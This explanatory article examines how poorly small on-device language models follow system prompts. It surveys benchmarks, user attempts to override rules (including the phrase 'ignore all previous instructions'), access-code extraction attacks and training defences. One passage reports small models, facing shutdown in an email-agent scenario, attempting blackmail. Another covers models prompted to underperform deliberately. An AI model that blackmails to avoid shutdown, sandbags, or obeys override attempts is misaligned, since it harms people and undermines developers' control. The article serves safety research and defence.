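# Safety guardrails for small on-device language models that do not reliably follow system prompts

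## Small language models on devices and what a system prompt does

A small language model is a text-generating program compact enough to run on a phone, laptop, toy or household appliance without a server. Such models have roughly 0.1 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Companies that put them into products mostly steer them with a system prompt, which is a set of written instructions that comes before anything the user says. Many small models follow system prompts poorly. A company that wants dependable behaviour can train the model to follow instructions better, or train the safe behaviour in directly so that it doesn't depend on an instruction. It can also add a second model as a checker, or restrict what the first model can say and do.

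### How a model turns text into a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the process until the reply is complete. For Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models (anyone can download, run and alter them), Google DeepMind recommends drawing at random from the 64 most likely tokens, so the same question can get a different reply each time.

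Training adjusts a model's parameters, also called weights, in two broad stages. Pre-training teaches the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This makes it good at continuing documents but bad at conversation. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests paired with good replies, until answering becomes the likely continuation. Google DeepMind publishes Gemma 4 in both forms, and conversational products use the instruction-tuned one.

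Even after instruction tuning, the model receives a single sequence of tokens. A chat template is the fixed format that turns a conversation into that sequence, with special markers to show which text came from the developer, the user and the model. In Google DeepMind's sample code, the developer writes a "system" entry that tells the model to be a helpful assistant and a "user" entry that asks for a joke about saving memory. One function call combines both into a single sequence. Phone apps do the same. *Run an LLM and Whisper on the Phone, With No Server Bill* (Almog, 2026) describes a developer toolkit that reads the template from the model file, so the app's author never has to see it.

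### Why the system prompt is only text

The system prompt is the text a developer puts in the entry labelled "system". The model processes this text and the markers around it with the same arithmetic it uses for the user's text. Any extra authority the system prompt has comes from training on many examples in which replies complied with the text in that position. An instruction to avoid violence makes a violent continuation less probable but not impossible, so software that samples tokens by probability will sometimes produce one.

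Some models have no separate place for the developer's text. The chat template of Gemma 3 27B has no system role and joins the system text to the user's message, so the model receives the developer's rules and the user's request as one speaker's words (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). Gemma 4, the next generation, added a system role, but the role does not always give an instruction more weight. *How Language Models Choose Sides*, the same 2026 paper, reports that when two instructions conflicted, putting one of them in the system position gave it no advantage on Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest of the family, some on the next size up, and a good deal more on the 31-billion-parameter version.

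Unlike a system prompt, a true setting is enforced by software, and Almog's toolkit has one for JSON, a structured data format. If the developer asks for JSON output, the software applies a grammar that rules out anything that would break the format, so the result always parses. If the developer instead wrote "reply in JSON" in the system prompt, a small model would comply only some of the time. The grammar restricts the choice of token after the model has computed its probabilities, so it works whether or not the model follows instructions, but nobody has an equally simple grammar for a rule such as "avoid violence".

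The company that writes the system prompt is often not the one that trained the model. Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* says that app developers can use the phone's built-in model directly and replace its instructions mid-session. The model's maker therefore has to train it to follow instructions the maker has never seen, and the app developer relies on that training.

### Why devices get small models

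Memory is the main constraint. Conventional language models need all their weights in working memory while they run, and the space those weights take up is easy to estimate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 1 billion parameters needs 2 GB and one with 27 billion needs 54 GB. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, with some loss of precision. At 4 bits, the same models need about 0.5 GB and 13.5 GB.

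Real model files are larger than their calculated size. Almog puts a half-billion-parameter model at 4 bits at around 400 MB, where the formula gives 250. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) gives 18 GB for a good 4-bit build of a 27-billion-parameter model. The files are larger partly because "4-bit" formats usually keep some portions of the model at higher precision and store extra scaling numbers alongside the weights. The context window, the text the model is currently working on, also takes memory, and Google warns that its memory figures for Gemma 4 leave it out. It takes more memory as it grows, and a long system prompt adds to it.

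An app can use only a fraction of a phone's memory. An engineer who works on mobile models estimates in *Mobile AI is different* (Separate Concerns, 2026) that an app on an 8 GB phone can rely on no more than about 2 GB, because the operating system shuts down apps that use too much. PrismML says a 12 GB iPhone will offer an app about 6 GB. Neither figure is an official limit, and only the engineer's describes what works reliably. An ordinary 4-bit build of a 27-billion-parameter model is too large for either. Newer phones may not solve the problem, since memory has become expensive and, as Separate Concerns notes, the Pixel 11 Pro has less of it than the Pixel 10 Pro.

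Several companies make models small enough to fit on devices. Google offers Gemma 4 in two sizes for phones, E2B and E4B, where the "E" stands for "effective". E2B has 2.3 billion parameters used for the main computation and about 2.8 billion more in lookup tables, which still take up space. Google also makes Gemini Nano, the model that comes with many Android phones. Its fourth version is based on Gemma 4 (Chou and Chang, 2026, *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*). The first phones with that version were the Pixel 11 series and Samsung's Galaxy Z Flip8 and Fold8 (Li, 2026, *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*). Across all versions, Gemini Nano had reached more than 140 million devices by April, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026).

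Apple has a 3-billion-parameter model called AFM 3 Core. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series includes four small models. In March, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the 9-billion and 4-billion versions as the most capable models under 15 billion parameters that handle both images and text. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* describes a reasoning model that runs on a phone in under 900 MB, and the company's *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* describes a larger model in the same series for laptops and phones.

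| Model | Parameters | Memory for the model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking | 1.2 billion | under 0.9 GB | Liquid AI |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6 billion | under 2.5 GB | Liquid AI |
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | about 1.5 GB (formula, at 4 bits) | Apple for the size |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 billion | about 2 GB (formula, at 4 bits) | Artificial Analysis for the size |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1 billion, 2.3 effective | 2.9 GB at 4 bits, 1.1 GB in the mobile build | Google |
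| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion, 4.5 effective | 4.5 GB at 4 bits, 2.5 GB in the mobile build | Google |

Engineers have found two ways to fit larger models on phones. One is to quantise them more heavily. PrismML compressed a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to just over 1 bit per weight, which reduced it to 3.9 GB, small enough to run on an iPhone 17 Pro. On the company's own benchmarks, the mathematics score fell only from 95.3 to 91.7, but instruction following, which matters more to anyone relying on a system prompt, fell from 78.4 to 65.8. (Whether compression also weakens trained-in refusals is discussed later.) The other way is to keep most of the model out of working memory. Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced keeps 20 billion parameters in the phone's flash storage and loads only the 1 to 4 billion that suit the request.

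Activating only a few parameters at a time does not reduce the memory a model needs. On December 4, Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, which TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes as a model for local deployment. It uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. According to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), it still needs 18 GB, so it suits a well-equipped laptop.

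Small models can be strong at some tasks and weak at others. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemma 4 E2B scored 37.5% on a 2026 mathematics competition, ahead of Gemma 3 27B at 20.8%. On a test of multi-step tasks with tools, E2B scored 24.5%, against 76.9% for the 31-billion-parameter model in the same family. Skill at competition mathematics is therefore a poor predictor of how well a small model will follow instructions over a long exchange.

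### What goes missing without a server

Developers run models locally because the product then works offline, each request is free, and users' private text stays on the device. But a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers has several safety tools. It can filter every message, check its logs to see what went wrong and how often, and close the accounts of people who repeatedly try to misuse the service. It can also improve the filter or fix a bad system prompt within a day.

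On a device that works without a server, any filter has to share a couple of gigabytes of memory with the model it monitors. Corrections arrive as software updates, which owners may ignore and a cheap toy may be unable to receive. The manufacturer also has no user account to close. Logging is still possible. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) presents a safety system for small models that records each decision to admit, block or release something. But the manufacturer learns nothing from the record if it never leaves the device.

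Zhou and colleagues argue that local deployment moves responsibility for safety from the model's provider to the developer of the product. In its documentation for Gemma 4, Google DeepMind similarly encourages developers to add safeguards suited to their own product. Many of the developers who take on this responsibility will be small firms with no safety staff.

### An offline toy, and three kinds of trouble

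A hypothetical talking bear for young children illustrates these problems. It has no internet connection and runs a 1-billion-parameter model whose 4-bit weights take up about half a gigabyte. The system prompt instructs the model to act as a friendly bear, avoid violence and never ask for a child's address. Hardware for such a toy already exists. Google ran the larger Gemma 4 E2B in about 1.5 GB of memory on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist computer the size of a bank card. It produced 8 tokens a second, which is faster than people talk. It read incoming text at 133 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token system prompt would delay the first reply by more than seven seconds unless the software stored the processed prompt in advance.

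The bear's rule about violence is harder to define than its rule about asking for an address. Many fairy tales include a threatening wolf, which may or may not count as violence. Asking for an address is fairly specific, and a programmer could list many of the ways to phrase it.

A small model can cause harm in ordinary use, without any attack, when it fails to follow its system prompt. For example, a five-year-old might ask a toy bear for a pirate story, and the bear might describe a stabbing. The harm from such failures depends on how often they happen in normal play, so halving the rate halves the harm.

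A user who tries to break the limits is harder to guard against. The five-year-old's older brother tells the bear that they are playing a game with no rules, and when that fails, he tries something else. He needs to succeed only once, so the manufacturer can learn little about how the bear will handle him from its average performance in normal conversations.

An owner with a screwdriver and a laptop can also copy the files off the bear's storage and delete the system prompt or retrain the weights. Zhou and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of models whose parameters are accessible. Guardrails in the bear's software offer little protection here, because the owner controls that software too. A claim that a safeguard works needs to specify which of these people it works against.

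Any safeguard that sorts unsafe material from safe has a miss rate, the share of unsafe items it lets through, and a false alarm rate, the share of safe items it blocks. Suppose the manufacturer adds a checker to the bear and tests it on 1,000 draft replies, of which 20 are unsafe. The checker lets through 3 of the 20 unsafe replies, a miss rate of 15%, and blocks 49 of the 980 safe ones, a false alarm rate of 5%.

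At those rates, the checker has blocked 66 replies, 49 of which were fine, so about three-quarters of the bear's refusals interrupt harmless play. Unsafe replies are rare in normal play, so even with a low false alarm rate, most blocked replies are safe. The manufacturer can make the checker more lenient, which reduces false alarms but lets more unsafe replies through.

The older brother changes the sum again. If each attempt draws an unsafe reply and the checker misses 15% of them, ten attempts get at least one past it about 80% of the time (1 − 0.85¹⁰), assuming independent attempts. In practice they are not quite independent, because he learns from the failures. He can also keep trying all afternoon without anyone at the company finding out.

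## How often small models disregard their instructions

No single rate describes how often small models disregard their system prompts, because researchers test several kinds of instruction following, and a small model can do well on one and badly on another. Some researchers test whether a model can drop a habit from training. Others give it user requests that conflict with the developer's instructions, ask it questions outside its assigned job, or add rules until it misses one.

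### Instructions that go against habit

Training gives a model a strong tendency to answer questions correctly. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) measured how often Qwen3.5 models still do this when the prompt calls for something else. They tested five model sizes, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on nine datasets. They gave each model every question under two instructions. One called for the normal answer, and the other called for a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, the opposite of a text's true sentiment, or twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. They averaged the results over three wordings of each instruction.

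Their measure is the Instruction-Following Failure Rate (IFFR):

IFFR = questions answered correctly under both instructions ÷ questions answered correctly under the normal instruction

The measure leaves out questions that the model gets wrong anyway. Otherwise, a model that knew nothing would look obedient, because it would give many wrong answers by accident.

On RACE-Middle, a set of reading questions from school English exams, the 0.8B model had an IFFR of 95.72%. Out of 1,000 such questions, it answers about 702 correctly under the normal instruction, and it still picks the right option on about 670 of those when the prompt asks for a wrong one. The 2B model answers 811 correctly and still gives the right answer on about 795 of them. The 27B model answers 950 correctly and keeps giving the right answer on only 39.

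| Qwen3.5 size | Correct under the normal instruction, RACE-Middle | IFFR, RACE-Middle | IFFR, ARC-Challenge (school science) | IFFR, Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 70.15% | 95.72% | 79.75% | 93.57% |
| 2B | 81.11% | 97.97% | 92.06% | 84.14% |
| 4B | 90.62% | 80.74% | 36.06% | 36.83% |
| 9B | 92.76% | 25.09% | 20.06% | 49.92% |
| 27B | 95.01% | 4.15% | 0.53% | 8.63% |

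Larger models generally follow instructions more often, but the improvement is uneven. On all three multiple-choice datasets, the 2B model ignored the instruction more often than the 0.8B model did, and on film reviews the 9B model did worse than the 4B. Some of the middle scores are also hard to interpret. The 9B model scored 25% on RACE-Middle, the same as would be expected from picking one of four options at random, so that score alone can't show whether the model understood the instruction.

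Much of the variation in the mid-sized models' results comes from wording. On a set of sentences from financial news, the 9B model's average IFFR was 57.29%, with a standard deviation of 47.46 points across the three wordings. A spread that wide is only possible if one wording almost always worked and another mostly failed. Rewording did not help the 2B model on RACE-Middle, where all three versions failed about 98% of the time.

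The 2B model looks much better on arithmetic, with an IFFR of 21% to 24%. Doubling an answer may be easier because the model can solve the problem as usual and then add a step. But the measure counts only the original answer as a failure, so a failed attempt at doubling also passes. One of the three arithmetic scores also comes from a very small sample. The 2B model solved only about 11 of that dataset's 180 problems under the normal instruction, so its score of 21.51% represents two or three questions.

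The study is of limited use for on-device products because Farajidizaji and Raina cover a single model family and don't mention a system prompt. They joined the instruction to the question and put both through the chat template, which makes the instruction closer to a user's request than to a developer's rule.

An older test suggests that the weakness extends beyond Qwen. *KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) had models from several families answer multiple-choice questions and then make a simple change to the answer, such as printing it in capitals. Compared with their scores when they only had to name the right letter, models under 7 billion parameters scored 70% to 91% lower, and the largest models, including GPT-4o, scored 36% to 46% lower. Some of the changes, such as printing text backwards, are difficult for a small model even if they don't conflict with its training, so the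 drop reflects both failure to follow instructions and inability to carry them out.

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) gave three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, compressed to about 5 bits per weight, a hard exam with ten options per question. Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly answered as usual when the system prompt told them to underperform deliberately, but both complied when it told them to pick the option least likely to be correct. On economics questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.6% with an ordinary prompt, 54.8% when told to underperform, and 2.4% when told to pick the least likely option.

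The third model, Llama-3-8B, did score lower when asked to, but mainly because it chose options E and F regardless of which answer was right. A developer who saw only the lower score would think the model had understood the request. So a model of around 7 billion parameters can go against its training if the instruction names a specific operation. An instruction like "Avoid violence" is closer to a vague goal, which may have no effect or a strange one.

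### When the user contradicts the developer

A different difficulty arises when the user asks for the opposite of what the system prompt says. Balp-Straffon and colleagues, who compared the Gemma 4 models, wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to reply in English or Spanish, to use emojis or none, and to write valid JSON or plain English. A program can check which instruction each reply follows.

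The researchers first gave each model one instruction at a time, so that none conflicted. All eight models complied at least 94% of the time, whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message. When instructions later conflicted and a model broke the developer's, it was rarely because the model couldn't follow it.

That 94% may not hold for the smallest models, because the test included nothing smaller than Gemma-4-E2B. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building small models into a mobile app, reports that a model under about 3 billion parameters, when asked for JSON, may wrap it in formatting marks, translate the field names into another language, or stop in the middle of a word.

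In the conflict test, the system prompt contained one instruction of the pair and the user's message contained the other. The developer's instruction won in 10% of trials on Llama-3.1-8B and in 96% on the most obedient model. A low score might only mean that a model favours whichever instruction comes last, so the researchers also ran the same pairs with both instructions in the user's message. The System Authority Delta compares the two arrangements:

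System Authority Delta = share of conflicts an instruction wins from the system prompt − share it wins when both instructions are in the user's message

A delta of zero means that the system prompt adds no authority.

| Model | Parameters | System Authority Delta |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 8 billion, 4.5 effective | +0.19 |
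| Gemma-3-27B | 27 billion | +0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 5.1 billion, 2.3 effective | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | −0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | −0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | −0.29 |

When two instructions conflicted, Llama-3.1-8B followed a given instruction 29 fewer times in every 100 if it was in the system prompt instead of the user's message. A developer who put a rule in the system prompt, as developers are supposed to, would have weakened it. Size helps within the Gemma 4 family, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model is near the bottom of the table and Gemma-4-E4B is near the top. Differences in training are the most likely cause.

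The phrasing of the user's message also affected compliance. When the user began by telling the model to ignore all previous instructions, both Llama models followed the system prompt in at most 2% of trials. The three models with clearly positive deltas did not show this drop. Adding a claim of absolute priority over user input to the system prompt raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 points but barely changed that of Llama-3.1-8B, the model that most needed the improvement.

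Small models also rarely mention it when they disregard a rule. Gemma-4-E2B pointed out the contradiction in 1% of its replies, compared with 15.2% for Gemma-4-E4B. A developer reading E2B's output would mostly see fluent text that followed the wrong person's instructions.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, tested models with six pairs of conflicting instructions on 100 writing tasks. Averaged over several ways of phrasing the prompts, a 7B Qwen model put the system prompt ahead of the user in 9.6% of replies and an 8B Llama model in 10.1%. GPT-4o, a far larger model from 2024, did so in only 40.8%, so the weakness isn't limited to small models. Adding a sentence that told the model to always follow the system's constraint raised the Llama model's rate from 6.8% to 10.8% on short prompts.

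Both teams used rules about language, format and style because a program can check them. Balp-Straffon and colleagues say it is unknown whether the results would hold for safety rules. Models might follow safety rules more reliably, since their training may already discourage violent or dangerous replies. Training doesn't reinforce a rule that exists only in the system prompt, such as keeping to one topic.

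### Keeping to a job

Many companies want an assistant that handles one kind of business and declines everything else. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested whether 20 open-weight models could do this, using system prompts they wrote for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. The prompts were thorough, and each one listed permitted and forbidden topics, supplied a fallback reply for out-of-scope requests, warned against attempts to override the rules, and gave examples of good answers and refusals.

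Each assistant then received 50 questions that it should answer and 3,351 that it should refuse. The latter came from a well-known set of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects unrelated to banking or appointments, such as mathematics. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model also disguised every exam question as the assistant's normal business, while leaving the question itself intact. The table gives results in English.

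| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 73.8% | 36.7% | 2.2% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 81.6% | 18.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 98.5% | 59.6% | 9.1% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 87.5% | 99.0% | 46.0% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 95.9% | 98.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% |
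| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |

The 1.7B model refused 18.5% of the off-topic questions and 18.4% of the questions it was supposed to answer, so the scope rule had no visible effect on which questions it refused. The 0.6B model did slightly better, refusing 37% of off-topic questions and 26% of legitimate ones. Both models almost never refused a disguised question.

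Beyond that point, size predicts refusals poorly. The 8B Qwen model refused more disguised questions than the 235B one, and the 70B Llama model refused hardly any. Turning on a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its thinking before it answers, raised the 4B model's refusals of plain off-topic questions from 59.6% to 92.1% but lowered the 8B model's from 99.0% to 47.7%. A developer can't assume that the next size up will be safer, or that a setting that helped one model will help another in the same family. The task is possible, since Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two large hosted models from 2025, each refused more than 95% of the disguised questions.

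Lei and colleagues also looked at what happens after a model has disregarded its instructions once. They set up five models of 15 to 70 billion parameters as human-resources assistants and opened each conversation with a disguised question that the model was likely to answer. All five then refused fewer disguised questions on the next turn, and Phi-4's refusal rate fell from 66.7% to 8.3%. Once the older brother gets the bear to break a rule, he can therefore do it again more easily, at least until somebody restarts the conversation.

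When the researchers added a sentence after the user's message telling the model to refer back to its system prompt, Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate for disguised questions rose from 4.2% to 85.4%. It still accepted 98.3% of legitimate questions. Asking the model instead to restate the user's query in its shortest form before responding, which strips away some of the disguise, raised the refusal rate to 37.1%.

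The reminder sometimes made results worse. With it, Gemma-3 27B accepted only 37.1% of legitimate questions in English, down from 73.7%. The researchers tested these additions on open-weight models with at least 15 billion parameters and on two hosted models, so their value for a phone-sized model is unknown. An app could add the sentence automatically with almost no overhead, and a developer could test whether it helps in an afternoon.

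Small models do much better when judging scope is their only task. Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing*, had 22 open-weight models label each query as law, finance, healthcare or none of these. Gemma 4 E2B labelled 92.6% of the in-scope queries correctly and rejected 95.0% of the others. Qwen3.5 2B scored about 90% on both. The queries weren't disguised, so the scores aren't comparable with Lei's, but they suggest that a model of about 2 billion parameters can often recognise an off-topic question, even if it would answer it when acting as the assistant.

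Models below that size lack this ability. Gemma 3 1B rejected only 31.2% of the queries it should have rejected, and Gemma 3 270M rejected 4.5%. Some larger models rejected too much. Llama 3.2 3B rejected nearly everything and labelled just 18.1% of legitimate queries correctly. Šléher and colleagues attribute this to trouble with the required answer format, since showing models a few worked examples often fixed it. With the examples, Granite 4 Tiny, a 7B model, improved its accuracy on legitimate queries from 37.3% to 94.9%, but its rejection rate for the rest fell from 99.8% to 67.2%.

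### Many rules and long conversations

Developers tend to respond to each new failure by adding a rule to the system prompt. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested the effect of adding rules by having five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules at once, such as using or avoiding a certain word, or ending with an exact sentence. With 10 rules, 59% to 94% of essays followed all of them, depending on the model. With 40 rules, the range was 9% to 31%. With 80 rules, three of the models never produced a fully compliant essay, and the better of the other two did so in 1.9% of its essays.

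None of the five models is small. Two are Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, and the other three are hosted models from Anthropic and Google. A model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to do better.

Much of the collapse in compliance comes from the number of rules. If a model follows each rule with probability p, and the rules are independent, it follows all n of them with probability pⁿ. At 95% per rule, that is 60% for 10 rules and less than 2% for 80. The model still follows 76 of the 80 rules on average, but whether that is good enough depends on which four it misses, which the developer can't control. It is harmless for a toy bear to break a rule about keeping sentences short, but not a rule against asking for an address.

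Smaller models show the same decline with fewer instructions. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with up to ten rules and found that full compliance fell steadily as they added rules. They also found that using a model as a judge can overestimate compliance. GPT-4o judged 65.7% of one set of replies fully compliant, but a program that checked each rule found only 21.3%. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports a distinct drop in compliance in nearly all models once a prompt contains more than 15 constraints. The drop was steeper in reasoning models, including an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1.

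Small models can stop following even a single instruction as a reply gets longer. In one experiment in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), two small Qwen2.5 models had a system prompt to answer only in French. Over replies of 2,048 tokens, the 1.5B model stayed in French throughout in 84% of samples, and the 0.5B model in 31%. When the experimenters adjusted the smaller model's attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier text when the model computes the next token, so that the system prompt counted for more, that figure rose to 94%. The smaller model was therefore able to write in French for that long, but the instruction had less effect as the reply grew.

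Conversations have a similar effect. When a user wrote in English for eight turns, the 1.5B model kept replying in French to the end in 78% of 32 conversations. *Drift No More?* (2025) includes an exchange in which Llama-3.1-8B broke its word limit on the second and third turns, as conflicting requests about style accumulated, and followed it again after a reminder on the fourth. One exchange is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the French experiment and with the reminders in OffTopicEval, where the instruction was also available to the model but had too little influence on its output.

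### A safety instruction that worked

Small models do sometimes respond to safety rules in a system prompt. In 2026, researchers ran seven open-weight models through a scenario that Anthropic had written for much larger ones. The model plays an agent with access to a company's email and learns that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. With no safety instruction, Ministral 8B attempted blackmail in 18 of 100 runs and Gemma 3 12B in 28. Adding a safety instruction reduced these figures to 8 and 15. Anthropic saw a comparable reduction, from 96% to 37%, when it added such an instruction for a frontier model.

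With only 100 runs per condition, the true reductions could be much smaller or larger than half. Stronger evidence that the system prompt affects these models came from an instruction in the opposite direction. Blackmail rose to 68% for Ministral 8B and 61% for Gemma 3 12B after the addition of three lines instructing the model to use all available information, including personal information, and allowing any strategy. Qwen2.5 7B never attempted blackmail with or without those lines, so the choice of model mattered as much as the wording.

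Nobody in that scenario was asking for blackmail, which may be why the safety instruction had an effect. Across all these experiments, small models mostly ignore an instruction when something conflicts with it, whether that is a habit from training, a user who wants the opposite, or an off-topic question that the model can answer. In short exchanges, they mostly follow short, specific instructions that nothing conflicts with. The boundary between what they follow and what they ignore shifts with model size, and models below about 2 billion parameters can stop following even an unopposed instruction within one long reply.

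This evidence suggests that some of the bear's rules would hold better than others. Its 1-billion-parameter model would probably start out as a friendly bear but might fall out of character during a long story. The model is not prone to asking children for their addresses, so the rule against it would seldom be tested in normal play. The rule against violence is the most likely to fail, because children may ask for something it forbids, such as a sword fight.

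## The case for teaching small models to obey the system prompt

A system prompt takes little effort to write, and a parent or a regulator can read it to see what the product is supposed to do. The developer can change a rule by editing a sentence. The alternatives lack some of these advantages. Context distillation, for example, trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one, so every new rule requires more training. An app developer who uses a phone's built-in model may not be able to retrain it, but can still write its instructions.

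Poor obedience can also probably be fixed. Llama-3.1-8B can carry out simple instructions but gives the developer's instructions too little priority when the user contradicts them. Gemma-4-E4B, released two years later with the same 8 billion parameters, has a positive System Authority Delta, while Llama's is negative. Different companies trained the two models, so the gap may not be due to age, but Gemma's result shows that a model of this size can give the system prompt extra weight.

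### Marking who wrote what

The first step is to use a chat template with a real system role, which some models lack. The template for DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, puts the system text at the start of the conversation without labeling it. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) suspect that obeying system prompts was not a priority for DeepSeek. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey system prompts, and it beat R1 on all of their tests.

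A system role isn't enough by itself, as Gemma-4-E2B's results showed. The model also needs training that gives the role authority.

Mu and colleagues also tried labelling every token with its source, instead of only marking where each message starts and ends. This method, instructional segment embedding, adds a learned set of numbers for that source to the token's internal representation. It usually helped a little and sometimes hurt. It also requires changes to the code that runs the model, so it can't be used with some of the fastest standard software.

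### Training on examples of conflict

To teach models what the system role means, Mu and colleagues collected system prompts that people had written for real assistants on OpenAI's GPT Store and a similar site, HuggingChat. The prompts contained an average of 5.1 rules. One prompt has the model play Carlos, a duck in Baltimore harbour who may only quack and describe what he is doing.

The researchers kept 1,850 prompts for training and 14 for testing. For each training prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about five user messages that conflicted with the rules, such as one ordering Carlos to speak English, and five that did not. The messages without conflicts are essential because a model trained only on conflicts might learn to refuse everything. GPT-4o then wrote replies to all 18,497 messages.

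The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to make each token of GPT-4o's replies more probable. They mixed in about 130,000 examples from other datasets, including some attempts to override a system prompt. Preference training then used pairs of replies to the same message. GPT-4o wrote the better reply. The other came from Mistral 7B, which often ignores system prompts, and was the worst of its three attempts. The training algorithm, direct preference optimisation, raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, so the model also learns from examples of disobedience.

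The smallest model they trained was Llama 3.2 3B. The table shows the percentage of tests it passed.

| Test | Before training | After supervised training | After both stages | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic assistants, with and without conflicts | 37.7 | 45.6 | 65.7 | 65.3 |
| Conversations full of unrelated tasks | 46.6 | 38.3 | 72.0 | 54.6 |
| Users trying to break the rules of a game or security task | 52.2 | 68.3 | 77.3 | 91.7 |
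| Attempts to steal or bypass an access code | 58.4 | 64.7 | 69.5 | 85.6 |
| Precise instructions about form and wording | 58.7 | 56.2 | 78.1 | 78.1 |

After both stages, the 3B model matched GPT-4o on realistic assistants but did much worse against determined users. The first result may somewhat overstate the model's performance, because the test prompts came from the same sites as the training prompts and GPT-4o judged the replies, though its judgements agreed with the researchers' own on 94% of a sample. The trained model still failed about a third of the realistic assistant tests.

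Both stages seem to be necessary. When Mu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B only the preference training, its score on realistic assistants rose from 47.3% to 72.0%, but its score against access-code attacks fell from 55.5% to 46.9%, probably because only the supervised data contained attacks. A manufacturer training the bear's model would need examples of the older brother's tricks as well as ordinary play.

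### Rewarding obedience that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes three ways this can go wrong when the goal is to teach obedience. The model may fail because the task is too hard, which teaches it nothing about whose instruction to follow. A model used as the grader makes mistakes. And the model being trained may learn to refuse everything because that earns a high score.

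*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) presents a training set designed to avoid these problems. The tasks are easy, such as including the word "kiwi", writing valid JSON or keeping a PIN secret, and a short Python program grades each reply. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden. In one, the system prompt gives the model a password and states that it is not confidential, so refusing to reveal it counts as a failure.

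A second model writes the attacks. It reads the developer's rule, writes a user message meant to make the model in training break that rule, tests it, and revises it based on the result. When it stops or runs out of tries, its final message becomes a training example. The attacks therefore get harder as the model in training improves.

Guo and colleagues used this method on GPT-5-Mini, a hosted model whose size OpenAI does not disclose. Its average score across 16 tests of obedience rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score against human testers who adapted their attacks to its replies rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. When the system prompt contained a safety policy, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% with no loss of helpfulness. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell slightly, from 71% to 66%.

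GPT-5-Mini already followed system prompts far more reliably than a typical phone-sized model, so we can't use these figures to predict how much a small model would gain. OpenAI has released the training set, so makers of small models can train on it and measure the gain.

Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues used a similar method on smaller models in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025). They started with 7,192 tasks for which a program can check whether the instructions were followed, and had Claude rewrite half of the user messages to conflict with the system prompt. In one example, the system prompt requires at least eight highlighted sections and the user asks for no special formatting. Before answering, the model writes out its reasoning about which instruction takes precedence.

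The table shows how often each model handled conflicts correctly on a separate test. In the middle column, the untrained model could reason before answering and was told to consider which message took precedence.

| Model | Untrained, reasoning only | Untrained, reasoning and instruction | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning (about 4B) | 20.2% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
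| Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
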